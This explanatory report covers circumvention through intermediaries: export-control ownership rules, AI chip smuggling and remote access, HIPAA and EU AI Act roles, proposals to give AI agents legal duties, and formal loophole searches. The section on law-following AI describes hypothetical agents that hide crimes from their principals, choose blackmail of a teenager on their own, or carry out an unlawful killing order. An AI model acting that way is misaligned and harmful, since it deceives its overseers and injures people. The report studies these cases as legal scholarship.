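The table applies this test to Alder and a second listed company, Beech. Cedar and Dogwood are unlisted, and other unlisted investors own any stakes not shown. The last column gives the listed companies' economic share, which is their share of the profits, calculated by multiplying the stakes along each chain.

| Holdings | Company tested | Total that counts | Covered? | Economic share |
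|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder has 30% of Cedar, Beech has 20% | Cedar | 30 + 20 = 50 | yes | 50% |
| Alder has 49% of Cedar | Cedar | 49 | no | 49% |
| Alder has 50% of Cedar, Cedar has 50% of Dogwood | Dogwood | 50 | yes | 25% |
| Alder has 49% of Cedar, Cedar has 100% of Dogwood | Dogwood | 0 | no | 49% |
| Alder has 60% of Cedar; Alder has 40% of Dogwood and Cedar has 10% | Dogwood | 40 + 10 = 50 | yes | 46% |

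In the third row, Alder's 50 per cent stake brings Cedar into C. Cedar's whole stake in Dogwood then counts, although only half of it belongs economically to Alder. In the fourth row, Cedar stays outside C, so its stake in Dogwood does not count. The rule therefore does not cover Dogwood, although Alder's economic share is nearly twice as large as in the third row. In a chain of four 50 per cent holdings, Alder's share of the last company's profits would be only 6.25 per cent, but the rule would still cover that company.

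This result makes more sense when we consider who makes decisions. An owner with half the votes can usually block what it dislikes, and a company under its influence can do the same to the next company in the chain. Multiplying the stakes shows who gets the money, not who influences decisions. But the test uses ownership only as a rough sign of influence, and a 49 per cent owner whose fellow shareholders never vote may have more influence than a 50 per cent owner facing a single determined partner.

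The rule applies along a chain one link at a time, like Chellas's axiom about acting through another, so the Bureau does not have to list every possible intermediary. Exporters must treat Cedar like a listed company because of who owns it, whether or not Cedar has passed anything to Alder or intends to.

### Owners with different restrictions

When a company's listed owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply to the company. In the Bureau's example, Company A owns 35 per cent of Company C, and Company B owns 15 per cent. Exporters need a licence to send A anything subject to the export regulations, and the Bureau presumes that it will refuse applications. For B, they need a licence for fewer goods, and the Bureau reviews applications case by case. Exporters must apply A's restrictions to C, and would have to even if A owned 15 per cent and B owned 35.

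Exceptions also follow ownership. JSC Integral, a listed company involved with the International Space Station, can sometimes receive goods under an exception for government-related work, and so can a foreign company in which it holds half. If that company has a second listed owner that does not qualify for the exception, the company can't use it either.

Without this provision, a heavily restricted company could take a less restricted partner and buy on the partner's terms. But the provision can go further than its purpose requires, since a partner with a small stake may have little control over where the goods go. An affiliate can ask the Bureau to exclude it from its owner's listing, and the committee can do so if it sees no significant risk of diversion to the listed owner.

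With a precise threshold, companies also know how to stay below it. If Alder owns exactly half of Cedar, it can sell 1 per cent to a friendly investor, and the rule no longer covers Cedar. The Bureau chose 50 per cent mainly to match the Treasury's practice, and asked for comments on whether the figure should be lower. It can still list companies below the threshold by name, but it then has to go back to finding those affiliates one at a time.

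### The Treasury's 50 Percent Rule

The Treasury had used an ownership test for many years before the Bureau adopted one. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps a list of people and companies whose property it has blocked, so Americans may not deal in that property without permission. Under the 50 Percent Rule, the office also treats a company as blocked if people or companies on the list own at least half of it.

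The office first applied the test to single owners. According to Greenberg Traurig's *US Treasury Raises Bar on Corporate Compliance Obligations*, the office had never specified how it would treat several blocked owners with smaller stakes. If two blocked partners each held 49 per cent of a company, a bank could not tell from the office's guidance whether the company was blocked. In August 2014 the office issued new guidance that adds the stakes together, so two blocked owners with 25 per cent each are enough to block a company.

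| | Treasury's 50 Percent Rule | Commerce's Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whose ownership counts | people and companies with blocked property | companies on the Entity List and military end-user list, and some people and companies under Treasury sanctions |
| Threshold | 50%, adding stakes together | 50%, adding stakes together |
| Main effect | Americans may not deal in the company's property | exporters need a licence for goods under US export controls |
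| American companies | covered | not covered |
| Status in late November 2026 | in force | suspended |

In March 2024, the Bureau required exporters to get licences for goods going to certain people and companies under Treasury sanctions. When exporters asked which ownership test applied, it told them to use its own standard, which was legally distinct from the Treasury's. A subsidiary could therefore be blocked under the Treasury's rule but fall outside the Bureau's. The Bureau's rule also covered deals abroad that involved no Americans.

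### Six weeks in force

The Affiliates Rule was in force for six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year. The second notice in the Federal Register (2025) also provided for the rule to return automatically with the same wording. In November 2026, the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed that return by about two months.

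| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | the Affiliates Rule takes effect |
| 10 November 2025 | a one-year suspension begins |
| 9 November 2026 | the Bureau extends the suspension |
| 10 January 2027 | the suspension is due to end |

The legally distinct standard applies again during the suspension (Arnold & Porter, *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year*, 2025). So Cedar can buy goods for its own factory on the same terms as any other unlisted company.

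The United States suspended the rule for a year in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). When the two governments extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027, the United States extended the suspension to the same date. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* predicts that the rule will remain a bargaining tool, so the January date is uncertain.

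The Treasury's ownership test remains in force, so the suspension of the Affiliates Rule does not show that such tests fail. But it has left little chance to see whether the rule reduces trade through subsidiaries. Even in the six weeks before the suspension, a temporary licence let exporters carry on with some deals, including certain joint ventures with American companies. The delay also gives listed companies more than a year's notice of the ownership threshold, which is enough time to sell a few shares in their subsidiaries and fall below it.

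### Companies outside the ownership test

The rule does not cover a company that Alder controls without owning half of it, for example by appointing most of the directors or running the company under a management contract. The Bureau treats a significant minority stake or shared board members as a "red flag", its term for a warning sign that an exporter should investigate. If the exporter investigates and finds nothing to show that the goods will go to Alder, it can make the sale.

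The rule also extends a listing only downward, from an owner to the companies it owns. If an unlisted parent owns Alder, the rule does not cover the parent, although the Bureau advises caution in dealing with it. The rule does not cover the parent's other subsidiaries either, unless listed companies hold enough of their shares. A corporate group with one listed member could therefore buy through a sister company without any change in ownership.

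The rule doesn't cover American companies, even those wholly owned by a listed company. A seller inside the United States can therefore supply an American subsidiary of Alder without the rule treating the subsidiary as listed. The subsidiary still has to follow export controls, so it would need a licence to send restricted goods to its parent. The risk of diversion depends on whether it obeys the law when it sends the goods abroad.

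The Entity List sometimes names an address instead of a company because many suspicious deals pass through that address. An exporter then needs a licence to deal with a party operating there. The Affiliates Rule does not extend this restriction to those parties' subsidiaries elsewhere, because many unrelated companies may share the address of an office that provides registration services. Covering all their subsidiaries would restrict businesses whose only connection with a suspicious company is a shared registration service.

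An unrelated reseller is harder to deal with. If a trading company that shares no owners with Alder buys a machine tool and resells it to Alder, no ownership calculation will connect the two companies. Other export controls still apply when the exporter knows where the tool is going, but the reseller has good reason not to tell the exporter.

### Exporters who cannot see ownership

The main objection to the Affiliates Rule is that exporters often cannot find out who owns their customers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* describes the duty to investigate as "eye-popping". When the law restricts only the parties it names, an exporter can check an order by searching the list. Under the Affiliates Rule, a search that finds nothing does not show that the customer is unrestricted, because the government's screening list omits some companies the rule covers.

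What exporters must do depends on what they know:

| What the exporter knows about the buyer | What the exporter must do |
|---|---|
| Listed companies own at least half of it | get any licence that its listed owners would need, unless an exception applies |
| A listed company has a stake of unknown size | find out the size, get any licence required or use an exception |
| A listed company has a significant minority stake | investigate whether the goods might reach that company |
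| Nothing suggests a listed owner | take care, and accept liability if there is one |

The last row is the harshest because liability is strict. An exporter who sells to a covered company without a licence breaks the rule even without knowing about the owner, although the Bureau considers the exporter's knowledge when setting the penalty. Even a careful exporter may rely on shareholder records that are out of date by the time the goods leave.

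The Bureau accepts that checking ownership takes longer than checking names, especially for private companies and in countries with poor records. It replies that exporters should already be doing such checks to comply with the Treasury's rule, and can buy the information from specialist firms. That is reasonable for a large American exporter that already traces its customers' owners and only has to compare them with another list. It is less convincing for a foreign distributor of American goods, which may have had less reason to follow the Treasury's rule.

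The Bureau expected the changes to produce 245 more licence applications a year, along with 35 requests from affiliates for exclusion. At its estimate of 29.4 minutes per application, exporters would spend about 120 hours a year on the application forms. But most of the burden probably comes from investigating customers who turn out not to need a licence. We also can't infer how many affiliates the rule covers from the number of applications, because an affiliate might lead to several applications, or to none if exporters stop selling to it.

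When the law lists restricted parties by name, the government has to search for their affiliates, and any it misses can keep buying. The Affiliates Rule moves much of that work to exporters and penalizes them if they fail at it. This makes sense if exporters know their customers better than officials do, but less sense when a customer's owner is hiding, because a government can demand records that a seller cannot get.

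### Megaspeed and the diversion of AI chips

Government inquiries can take a long time, as they did with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought Nvidia's AI chips. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 over suspected chip diversion. The department sought Nvidia's sales records in May 2025 and inspected a site with Singaporean officials in June. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list that month, and the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

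The Bureau added Megaspeed to the Entity List in late November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection. Senator Maria Cantwell had accused the Commerce Department of delaying despite repeated warnings. Officials may have had reasons to wait, such as protecting the criminal investigation, but a restriction by name could not apply to Megaspeed until they named it.

Megaspeed is suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips into China. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the Bureau based the listing on a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and the other companies listed with it would be involved in diversion. That risk is enough for a listing, but it is not a finding that Megaspeed diverted any chips. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. The Bureau also listed a Singapore unit of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denied ever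 diverting restricted chips.

An ownership test might not have helped an exporter dealing with Megaspeed. The company began as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business, and American investigators spent more than a year examining its ownership and sales. An exporter would have had to work out who owned it with fewer investigative powers. If no listed company owned at least half of Megaspeed, the Affiliates Rule would not have covered it even while the rule was in force.

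The new list also included Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. The Bureau had to name it separately because, with the rule suspended, listing Megaspeed alone would not have covered a legally distinct subsidiary. If the rule had been in force and Megaspeed owned at least half of Speedmatrix, listing Megaspeed would have covered both Speedmatrix and any replacement that Megaspeed set up in the same way.

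Commentators disagreed about whether the listing left another gap. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports an objection from Chris McGuire, a former export controls official. He pointed out that the Bureau had omitted a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, and argued that the listing would therefore barely affect Nvidia chips, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware replied that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that the listing adds a presumption that the Bureau will refuse a licence. If so, the gap is limited to less powerful chips. It comes from how the rules describe the goods, so naming more companies would not close it.

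### Renting the chips in another country

A company can also use restricted chips without receiving them, by renting computing power from a data centre abroad. Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, another Chinese technology company, had trained AI models this way on advanced Nvidia chips. Unlike smuggling, this route allows the chips to stay in the data centre, whose owner is the intermediary.

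In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security responded with a rule on remote access. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November, while the Affiliates Rule was still suspended.

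The new rule describes the restricted customers instead of naming them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a licence requirement for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to or for certain companies. It covers companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese company's new subsidiary in Singapore therefore fits the description from the day it opens. The words "to or for" seem to include computing power that someone else rents on the company's behalf.

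A supplier needs this licence only if it knows that the data centre will provide the computing power in question. According to MeriTalk, the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing capacity, added up across linked data centres. A supplier might not know about a customer who rents through an unrelated broker, and could not identify that customer by checking who owns the data centre.

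Another part of the rule relies less on tracing customers. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the supplier meets reporting requirements. Shipments to other buyers in those countries used to be allowed by default, but a supplier now needs the Bureau's approval to ship to an unknown reseller in Singapore even if nobody has linked the reseller to a listed company.

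The licence requirement also burdens honest buyers. A Brazilian university that wants advanced chips for medical research now needs its supplier to get a licence, although nobody suspects the university of wrongdoing. The requirement also covers only listed countries, so a reseller may be able to move its business to a country that the Bureau has not yet listed.

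## What happens when the law assigns duties by role?

Many statutes, like the rule on remote access to chips, describe the parties they cover instead of naming them. They assign duties to roles such as "employer" or "provider" and define each role by what somebody does. Anyone who starts doing the job takes on its duties, so officials do not have to find them first.

Assigning duties by role still leaves gaps. Someone may cause the harm without doing any of the jobs the statute defines, and a company that can rearrange its business can often choose which job it appears to be doing.

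### Covered entities and their contractors

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) became law in 1996. Its privacy rules bind three kinds of "covered entities": health plans, clearinghouses that convert billing data between formats, and health care providers that send information electronically for standard transactions such as insurance claims. These roles suited the law's standards for electronic billing, but they fit privacy less well, because a therapist who takes only cash and never files an electronic claim is not covered, however sensitive her notes are.

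Suppose a clinic sends its doctors' recorded dictation to a typing company, which stores the files with a hosting company. All three hold the same patients' records, but at first only the clinic was a covered entity. The Department of Health and Human Services had no power to regulate the typing company directly, so it required the clinic to sign a contract in which the company, as a "business associate", promised to protect the records. If the company left them on an open server, the clinic could end the contract or sue, but the department could not fine the company. The clinic broke the law only if it knew of a pattern of violations and failed to act.

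Congress closed this gap in 2009 with the HITECH Act, which applied HIPAA's security requirements, some of its privacy limits, and its penalties directly to business associates. In January 2013, the department issued a rule that extended the definition of "business associate" to subcontractors and gave all business associates until September 2013 to comply. Most covered entities had been under the privacy rules since April 2003, ten years before the rules fully applied to their contractors.

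The amended definition applies one link at a time, like the Affiliates Rule. The typing company is a business associate because it handles records for the clinic, and the hosting company is one because it stores them for the typing company. Neither can avoid that status by refusing to sign a contract, since it depends on what a company does with the records.

| Who holds the health data | Under the original rules | Since the amendments |
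|---|---|---|
| Clinic that bills insurers electronically | bound directly | bound directly |
| Typing company working for the clinic | bound only by contract | bound directly |
| Hosting company working for the typing company | bound only by contract, if at all | bound directly |
| App that the patient chose herself | not bound | not bound |
| Life insurer | not bound | not bound |

### Health data that no role covers

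Under HIPAA, a business associate works on behalf of a covered entity, such as a clinic. If a patient asks her clinic to send her record to a sleep-tracking app she found herself, the app's developer works for her, not the clinic, so HIPAA does not protect the developer's copy. If the clinic had hired the same developer to offer the same app to its patients, the developer would be a business associate, and HIPAA would protect its copy of the same record.

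Companies that sell genetic tests directly to the public are usually outside HIPAA too, as are data brokers and employers that hold health information in their role as employers. Other laws protect some of this information. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, requires many health apps to tell users about a breach. But those laws have their own definitions, and a patient is unlikely to know that moving her record from one company to another has changed which law applies.

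Under HIPAA, a university that runs a hospital may also designate its health care units as the covered part of a "hybrid entity", which leaves most of the university outside the privacy rules. This spares unrelated departments, such as history, from medical record-keeping, but it lets the university help decide where its duties stop.

### Four roles in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, divides duties among the businesses that build, sell and use AI systems. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants.

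| Role | Who has it | Main duties for a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name | manage risks, document the system and have its conformity assessed |
| Deployer | whoever uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use | follow the instructions, assign human oversight and monitor the system |
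| Importer | whoever in the EU first markets a system under the name of a business outside it | check that the provider has done the assessment and paperwork |
| Distributor | anyone else in the supply chain who makes the system available | check for the conformity mark and the instructions |

Someone who uses a system only in private life has none of these roles. A man who runs a face-recognition program to identify a woman he saw on a train is not a deployer, although other laws may restrict him.

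A business's role can also change. Under Article 25, a deployer, importer or distributor becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. This stops a business from effectively taking over a system while keeping the lighter duties, but a business can still keep them by stopping just short of these conditions.

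### A taxonomy of "avoision"

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) look for such lines. They use "avoision" for conduct on the border between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They include only conduct that complies with the letter of the Act, runs against its intent and saves the firm money, so all of it is avoidance in the sense used here.

Firms have a considerable incentive to look for ways round the Act's purpose. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 or add up to 17 per cent to development costs. But the Act's heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, so firms also have reason to respect its wording. The taxonomy sorts the possible workarounds into three tiers.

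| Tier | What the firm tries to do | Possible move under the AI Act | Earlier example from another field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | stay outside the Act altogether | put a person between the system's advice and the decision, and argue that the system has no autonomy | seed producers used radiation and chemicals to alter crops that EU rules did not count as "genetically modified" |
| Exemptions | qualify for an exception | describe commercial work as scientific research | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research |
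| Categories | fall into a category with lighter duties | keep a model's training below 10²⁵ operations, above which stricter duties apply | Chrysler designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck |

### Who ends up as the provider?

In the third tier, Yew and colleagues describe "finger-pointing" between providers and deployers. Suppose a company, Larch, sells a program that ranks documents, and its manual rules out using the program for recruitment. Another company, Maple, uses it to rank job applications. By changing the purpose, Maple becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and Larch is no longer the provider for that use. Larch would normally have to give Maple information about the program, but the Act does not require it to hand over the documentation because the manual clearly excluded high-risk use.

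The duties now fall on a company that may be unable to inspect the program or test it properly. This is why Yew and colleagues think providers have a reason not to anticipate many of the ways customers will use their systems.

A narrow manual can also be honest. If Larch tested its program only on documents, it should tell its customers so. The Act's definition of "intended purpose" makes it somewhat easier to tell an honest manual from an evasive one, because it covers sales material as well as instructions. Larch could not easily rely on the manual if its sales staff had been pitching the program to recruitment departments.

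Deployers have the opposite incentive. Suppose Larch sells a system that it does describe as a recruitment tool, and Maple wants to adapt it. Maple becomes the provider if it makes a "substantial modification". Yew and colleagues suggest that a company like Maple might change the text prompts that guide the system instead of training it on new examples. The system's behaviour could change just as much, but Maple could more easily argue that the system itself had not changed.

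The Act's wording weakens that argument. It defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider's assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The definition does not depend on the technique, so a new prompt that made the system mark down older applicants could qualify. Proving that a change qualifies is the harder problem. Critics cited by Yew and colleagues object that the standard is not measurable, and Maple will usually be the first to judge whether it has made a substantial modification.

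The same thing has happened under the GDPR, which gives most duties to the "controller" of personal data and fewer to the "processor" that handles data for it. According to Yew and colleagues, when faced with a demand to inform students about their data, Microsoft argued that their school was the controller. A school may well be the controller formally but know far less than Microsoft about what the software collects.

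### A person between the system and the EU

The other strategy depends on who supplies the result to people in the EU. The Act applies to a provider or deployer based elsewhere if the system's output is used in the EU. Yew and colleagues imagine a firm that runs its models abroad and passes their output to a human there, who makes a decision affecting people in the EU.

A recruitment agency in Singapore, for example, might use AI to rank applicants for a job in Lisbon. An employee reads the ranking and sends the Lisbon client three names. The agency can argue that the client received the employee's judgement and never used the system's output. The employee is then an intermediary the Act does not mention. But people tend to rely too heavily on advice from AI, so the three names may be the top three in the ranking.

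To prevent circumvention, the drafters stated in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, that the Act should apply to foreign firms whenever they intend the output for use in the EU. Yew and colleagues reply that the agency could still dispute whether the AI produced what reached Lisbon. But the precedent they cite for arguments from geography does not favor the agency. When Google argued that an Illinois privacy law did not apply to processing on remote servers, the court refused to dismiss the case, because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois.

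### Predictions the Act has not yet tested

Yew and colleagues present these strategies as hypotheses. They found little documented avoision of the AI Act and relied largely on precedents from other fields, many outside the EU. Those precedents show that firms exploit definitions, but not how often firms will exploit the Act's. No court had interpreted the Act when they wrote, and they accept that some of the strategies may fail once courts do. They leave out lobbying and the writing of technical standards. They also grant that loopholes may be unavoidable in written law and sometimes lead to useful inventions.

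The test will also come later than they expected. They wrote that the Act would be in full effect by 2027, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendments also ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. Neither change affects who counts as a provider, so Larch and Maple still have the same incentives, and the delay gives them longer to arrange their contracts before the duties apply.

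### Laws that bind only persons

In both statutes, the businesses that switch roles are legal persons, a category that includes companies as well as human beings. Software is not a legal person, so the many prohibitions that bind only persons do not apply to it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, compare telling AI systems to follow the law with telling cows to follow it, since neither currently has any legal duties to breach.

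O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that this leaves an opening for principals. They consider AI agents that can carry out tasks on a computer as well as a human expert. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that serves its principal loyally and obeys the law only when breaking it would harm the principal more than it helped. Such an agent would have advantages over a human accomplice. It would not testify in return for a lighter sentence, its memory might be erasable, and it could hide its crimes even from its principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them.

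One of their two invented cases is set in 2028. A gang tells an agent to find members of an online chat group who have made large gains in cryptocurrency, and to extort money from them. The agent blackmails a 16-year-old, takes $90,000 and passes it to the gang. This case does not depend on the word "person", because the gang's members are persons and they ordered the extortion. A court could therefore treat the agent as their instrument, like a spring-gun.

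The case is harder if an investor tells the agent only to make as much money as it can from the chat group, and the agent decides on blackmail. The investor did not intend extortion, and the agent cannot commit it, so perhaps nobody has committed extortion. People may give such instructions often. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, participants were most dishonest when they could set a goal and leave the lying to the machine.

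In the second invented case, a president orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election rival. Human soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse, but the agents have none. The president may also be immune from prosecution under one reading of a 2024 Supreme Court decision, though O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that this reading is heavily contested.

| What the principal does | Position under existing law | What a duty on the agent would add |
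|---|---|---|
| orders the extortion | the principal commits it through an instrument | a refusal before anyone is harmed |
| sets a goal, and the agent chooses extortion | possibly no crime; the principal may owe compensation for carelessness | a refusal, and a recognised wrong by the agent |
| orders a killing while immune from prosecution | the order is unlawful, but prosecutors may be unable to charge the person who gave it | a refusal |

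### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues propose to make AI agents "legal actors". The law would recognise an agent's actions as the agent's own and impose duties on it, without giving it any rights. Developers and users would have to make sure their agents obey those duties, even when a principal orders otherwise. The duties would come mainly from criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law. In government and other high-stakes settings, anyone who wanted to use an agent might first have to show that it follows the law.

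The law can separate duties from rights, though duties without rights are unusual. Young children, for example, have rights but few duties. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares the proposal with Spanish law, which recognises certain entities without legal personality. Spain's tax code can treat an estate as a taxpayer before any heir has accepted it.

Many crimes also require a state of mind, such as intent, and it is controversial whether software can have one. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest inferring intent from an agent's instructions, training and written reasoning, much as juries infer it from what people do. Developers could also set the question aside, because an agent that never makes a false statement to obtain property complies with the law against doing so, whether or not it is capable of lying.

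One objection to giving AI agents legal duties is that an agent cannot go to prison or pay a fine with its own money. The duties would work only through the people who build and use the agent, so the law could instead require those people to prevent any act that would be illegal for a human. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, calls this the "Fictive Approach" and grants that it would be easier to introduce. Similar wording already appears in California's and New York's laws on advanced AI, which, as Kolt (2026) points out in *Superintelligence and Law*, refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

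O'Keefe thinks the comparison will work less well as agents behave less like people. An agent might copy itself, delegate work to the copies and deal with hundreds of people at once, and a jury could hardly ask whether a human who did the same would have broken the law. The comparison also fails for any law written only for AI, since no human could violate it. His third reason concerns proposals by some scholars to make the principals of AI agents liable in the way employers are for their employees' torts. An employer is liable only if the employee has committed a tort, and an agent without duties cannot commit one. The same obstacle protected Ines when she used a porter to whom no rule applied.

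### Do existing rules already reach the principal?

Several writers think courts can avoid much of the problem by looking at what the humans did. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) argues that today's agents resemble ordinary products and that two established branches of tort law can deal with them. Negligence covers people who fail to take reasonable care, and products liability covers manufacturers of defective goods. Neither requires the agent itself to have committed a legal wrong.

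Under the usual test of negligence, a developer or user should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. If a $50,000 filter would remove a 1 per cent chance of a $10 million loss, the expected loss is $100,000, so leaving the filter out is negligent. Responsibility would depend on who understood the danger. A developer can usually do the most to make an agent safe, but the investor who deployed one in a chat group after reading a warning about blackmail would have little excuse.

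Herbosch admits that victims may struggle to prove their case, because it may be unclear whether careful training would have prevented the harm, and the developer holds most of the evidence. One remedy comes from medical malpractice, where a court awards $40,000 if better treatment would have given a patient a 40 per cent chance of avoiding a $100,000 injury. Herbosch would also count poor training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer liable without proof of carelessness. These changes would adjust tort law rather than replace it, though Herbosch allows that more capable agents may require closer legal attention to the agent's own behaviour.

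*Acting with AI* (2026) starts instead from the rules on people who act together. Under an American restatement of tort law, a person is liable for acting under a common plan, for helping someone else breach a duty, or for helping to bring about a wrongful result while breaching a duty of their own. O'Keefe's difficulty applies to the second rule, because an AI agent has no duty to breach. The third looks more promising because it depends on the principal's own duty.

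The two camps are closer than they first appear. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend negligence to cases where a model causes economic or emotional injury by behaving much like a human wrongdoer. He also co-wrote *Law-Following AI* with O'Keefe and colleagues, and they present their proposal as a complement to making principals liable.

Existing rules seem to cover most of the investor's case. The victim could sue, and the prospect of paying damages would give investors and developers a reason to prevent blackmail, even if nobody were guilty of a crime. In the president's case, the threat of damages may deter nobody, because immunity often protects officials and the state from lawsuits as well as prosecution. Governments have relied partly on soldiers and civil servants who must refuse an unlawful order, and that safeguard is lost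 if an agent with no such duty takes over the job.

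## How can a specification be searched for routes through intermediaries?

Yew and colleagues looked for ways around the AI Act by thinking as a firm's lawyers might. A program can do part of this work if somebody has written the rules, and what each party can do, in a form it can process. The program takes the outcome that the rules should prevent and searches for a way to bring it about without breaking them.

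The model needs a set of states, a starting state s₀ and the transitions that actions make between states. The rules forbid some of these transitions. Let φ describe the unwanted outcome. In this model, the specification has a loophole if a state where φ is true can be reached from s₀ without using a forbidden transition. A program can check this by deleting every forbidden transition and then searching forward from s₀, as a planner does. If the program runs out of new states without finding one where φ is true, the model has no loophole.

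If the model is finite, the search always ends. The survey in the Journal of Applied Logics describes work that checks norms in this way, by removing the prohibited transitions and testing whether what remains meets the designer's objective. The work assumes that the rules leave at least one transition possible; without this assumption, rules that prevented everyone on a ward from doing anything would pass every safety test.

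On the ward, φ is "the patient has the sedative and no nurse gave it". Under the managers' rule, φ could still be reached, but the shortest route took four steps, by way of the tray, instead of two. The managers could have found this out by giving φ as the goal to any of the planners described earlier.

The main practical difficulty is the number of possible states, which doubles with each new fluent. A model with 30 fluents has more than a billion possible states, although many may never occur.

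### An agent with every unforbidden ability

The search can find only routes that go through actors in the model. Suppose the managers build their model before the ward buys a delivery robot. The model includes a nursing robot and a nurse. The robot can fetch the drug, hand it over or put it on a table, and the nurse can pick it up and give it. The search finds no permitted route to φ.

The managers could then add an agent that nobody has named. The following test is an illustration of the idea:

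1. Add an agent, X, and give X a copy of every action that anyone in the model can perform.
2. Delete the copies that the rules forbid to X.
3. Search for φ again.
4. For each route, ask who or what could play the part of X.

The search now finds a two-step route in which X fetches the sedative and hands it to the patient. This is a real gap, since no rule stops a stranger from giving out drugs, but it does not involve the nursing robot. If the cupboard opens only for the nursing robot and the nurse, the managers can remove X's ability to fetch. The shortest route then has four steps, in which the nursing robot fetches the drug and puts it on the table, and X picks it up and hands it to the patient.

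This is the tray plan in outline, and the test reveals it even though the model contains no delivery robot. The managers can now ask who or what might pick something up from a table and give it to a patient, such as a porter, a visitor, or a machine that the ward buys next year.

The same test can compare different wordings of the rule.

| Rule | Can X complete the route? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
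| The nursing robot must not hand over the sedative | yes | X is not the nursing robot |
| No robot may hand over the sedative | yes | X may be a porter |
| Only a nurse may hand over the sedative | only if some other action gives the patient the drug | the rule denies X the last step |

Under default permission, X can do so much that the test will raise many false alarms, and somebody has to sort through them. The test can also miss routes, because X has only the abilities that the model already gives to somebody. It would miss a drone that flies in through a window, for example. If a cupboard opens only when two people turn their keys together, one X may not be enough. The managers could add a second X, but this would make the search much larger.

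### Passing rights from hand to hand

Computer security has a closely related problem, with access rights in place of the sedative. A user who is not allowed to read a file might still obtain that right through other users. Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder developed the take-grant model in the 1970s to study when this can happen.

The model is a graph. Its vertices are subjects, which can act, such as users and running programs, and objects, which cannot, such as files. An arrow from x to y carries the rights that x has over y. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules by which a subject x can change the graph:

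- *Take*: if x has the take right over y, x can acquire any right that y has over a third vertex.
- *Grant*: if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x has over a third vertex.
- *Create*: x can make a new vertex and have any rights over it.
- *Remove*: x can give up rights that it has over another vertex.

Suppose a graph has four vertices, which are a doctor, a secretary, a visitor and a patient's file. The doctor may read the file and has the grant right over the secretary. The visitor has the take right over the secretary. No arrow joins the doctor to the visitor, so the doctor cannot give the visitor anything directly. But the doctor can grant the secretary the right to read the file, and the visitor can then take that right from the secretary, who serves as an intermediary without taking any action.

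Other arrangements give different results. In the table, the middle vertex is either the secretary or a shared folder, which is an object.

| Middle vertex | Arrows | Can the visitor get the right? | Who must act | Possible if the doctor will not grant it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| secretary or folder | doctor can grant to it, visitor can take from it | yes | doctor and visitor | no |
| secretary | doctor and visitor can both take from her | yes | all three | no |
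| folder | doctor and visitor can both take from it | no | | |
| secretary | she can take from both doctor and visitor | yes | secretary and visitor | yes |

The second row is surprising, because nobody there has a grant right to begin with. It works because the secretary can create one:

1. The secretary creates a new folder, with take and grant rights over it.
2. The doctor takes the grant right over the folder from the secretary.
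3. The doctor grants the folder the right to read the file.
4. The visitor takes the take right over the folder from the secretary.
5. The visitor takes the right to read the file from the folder.

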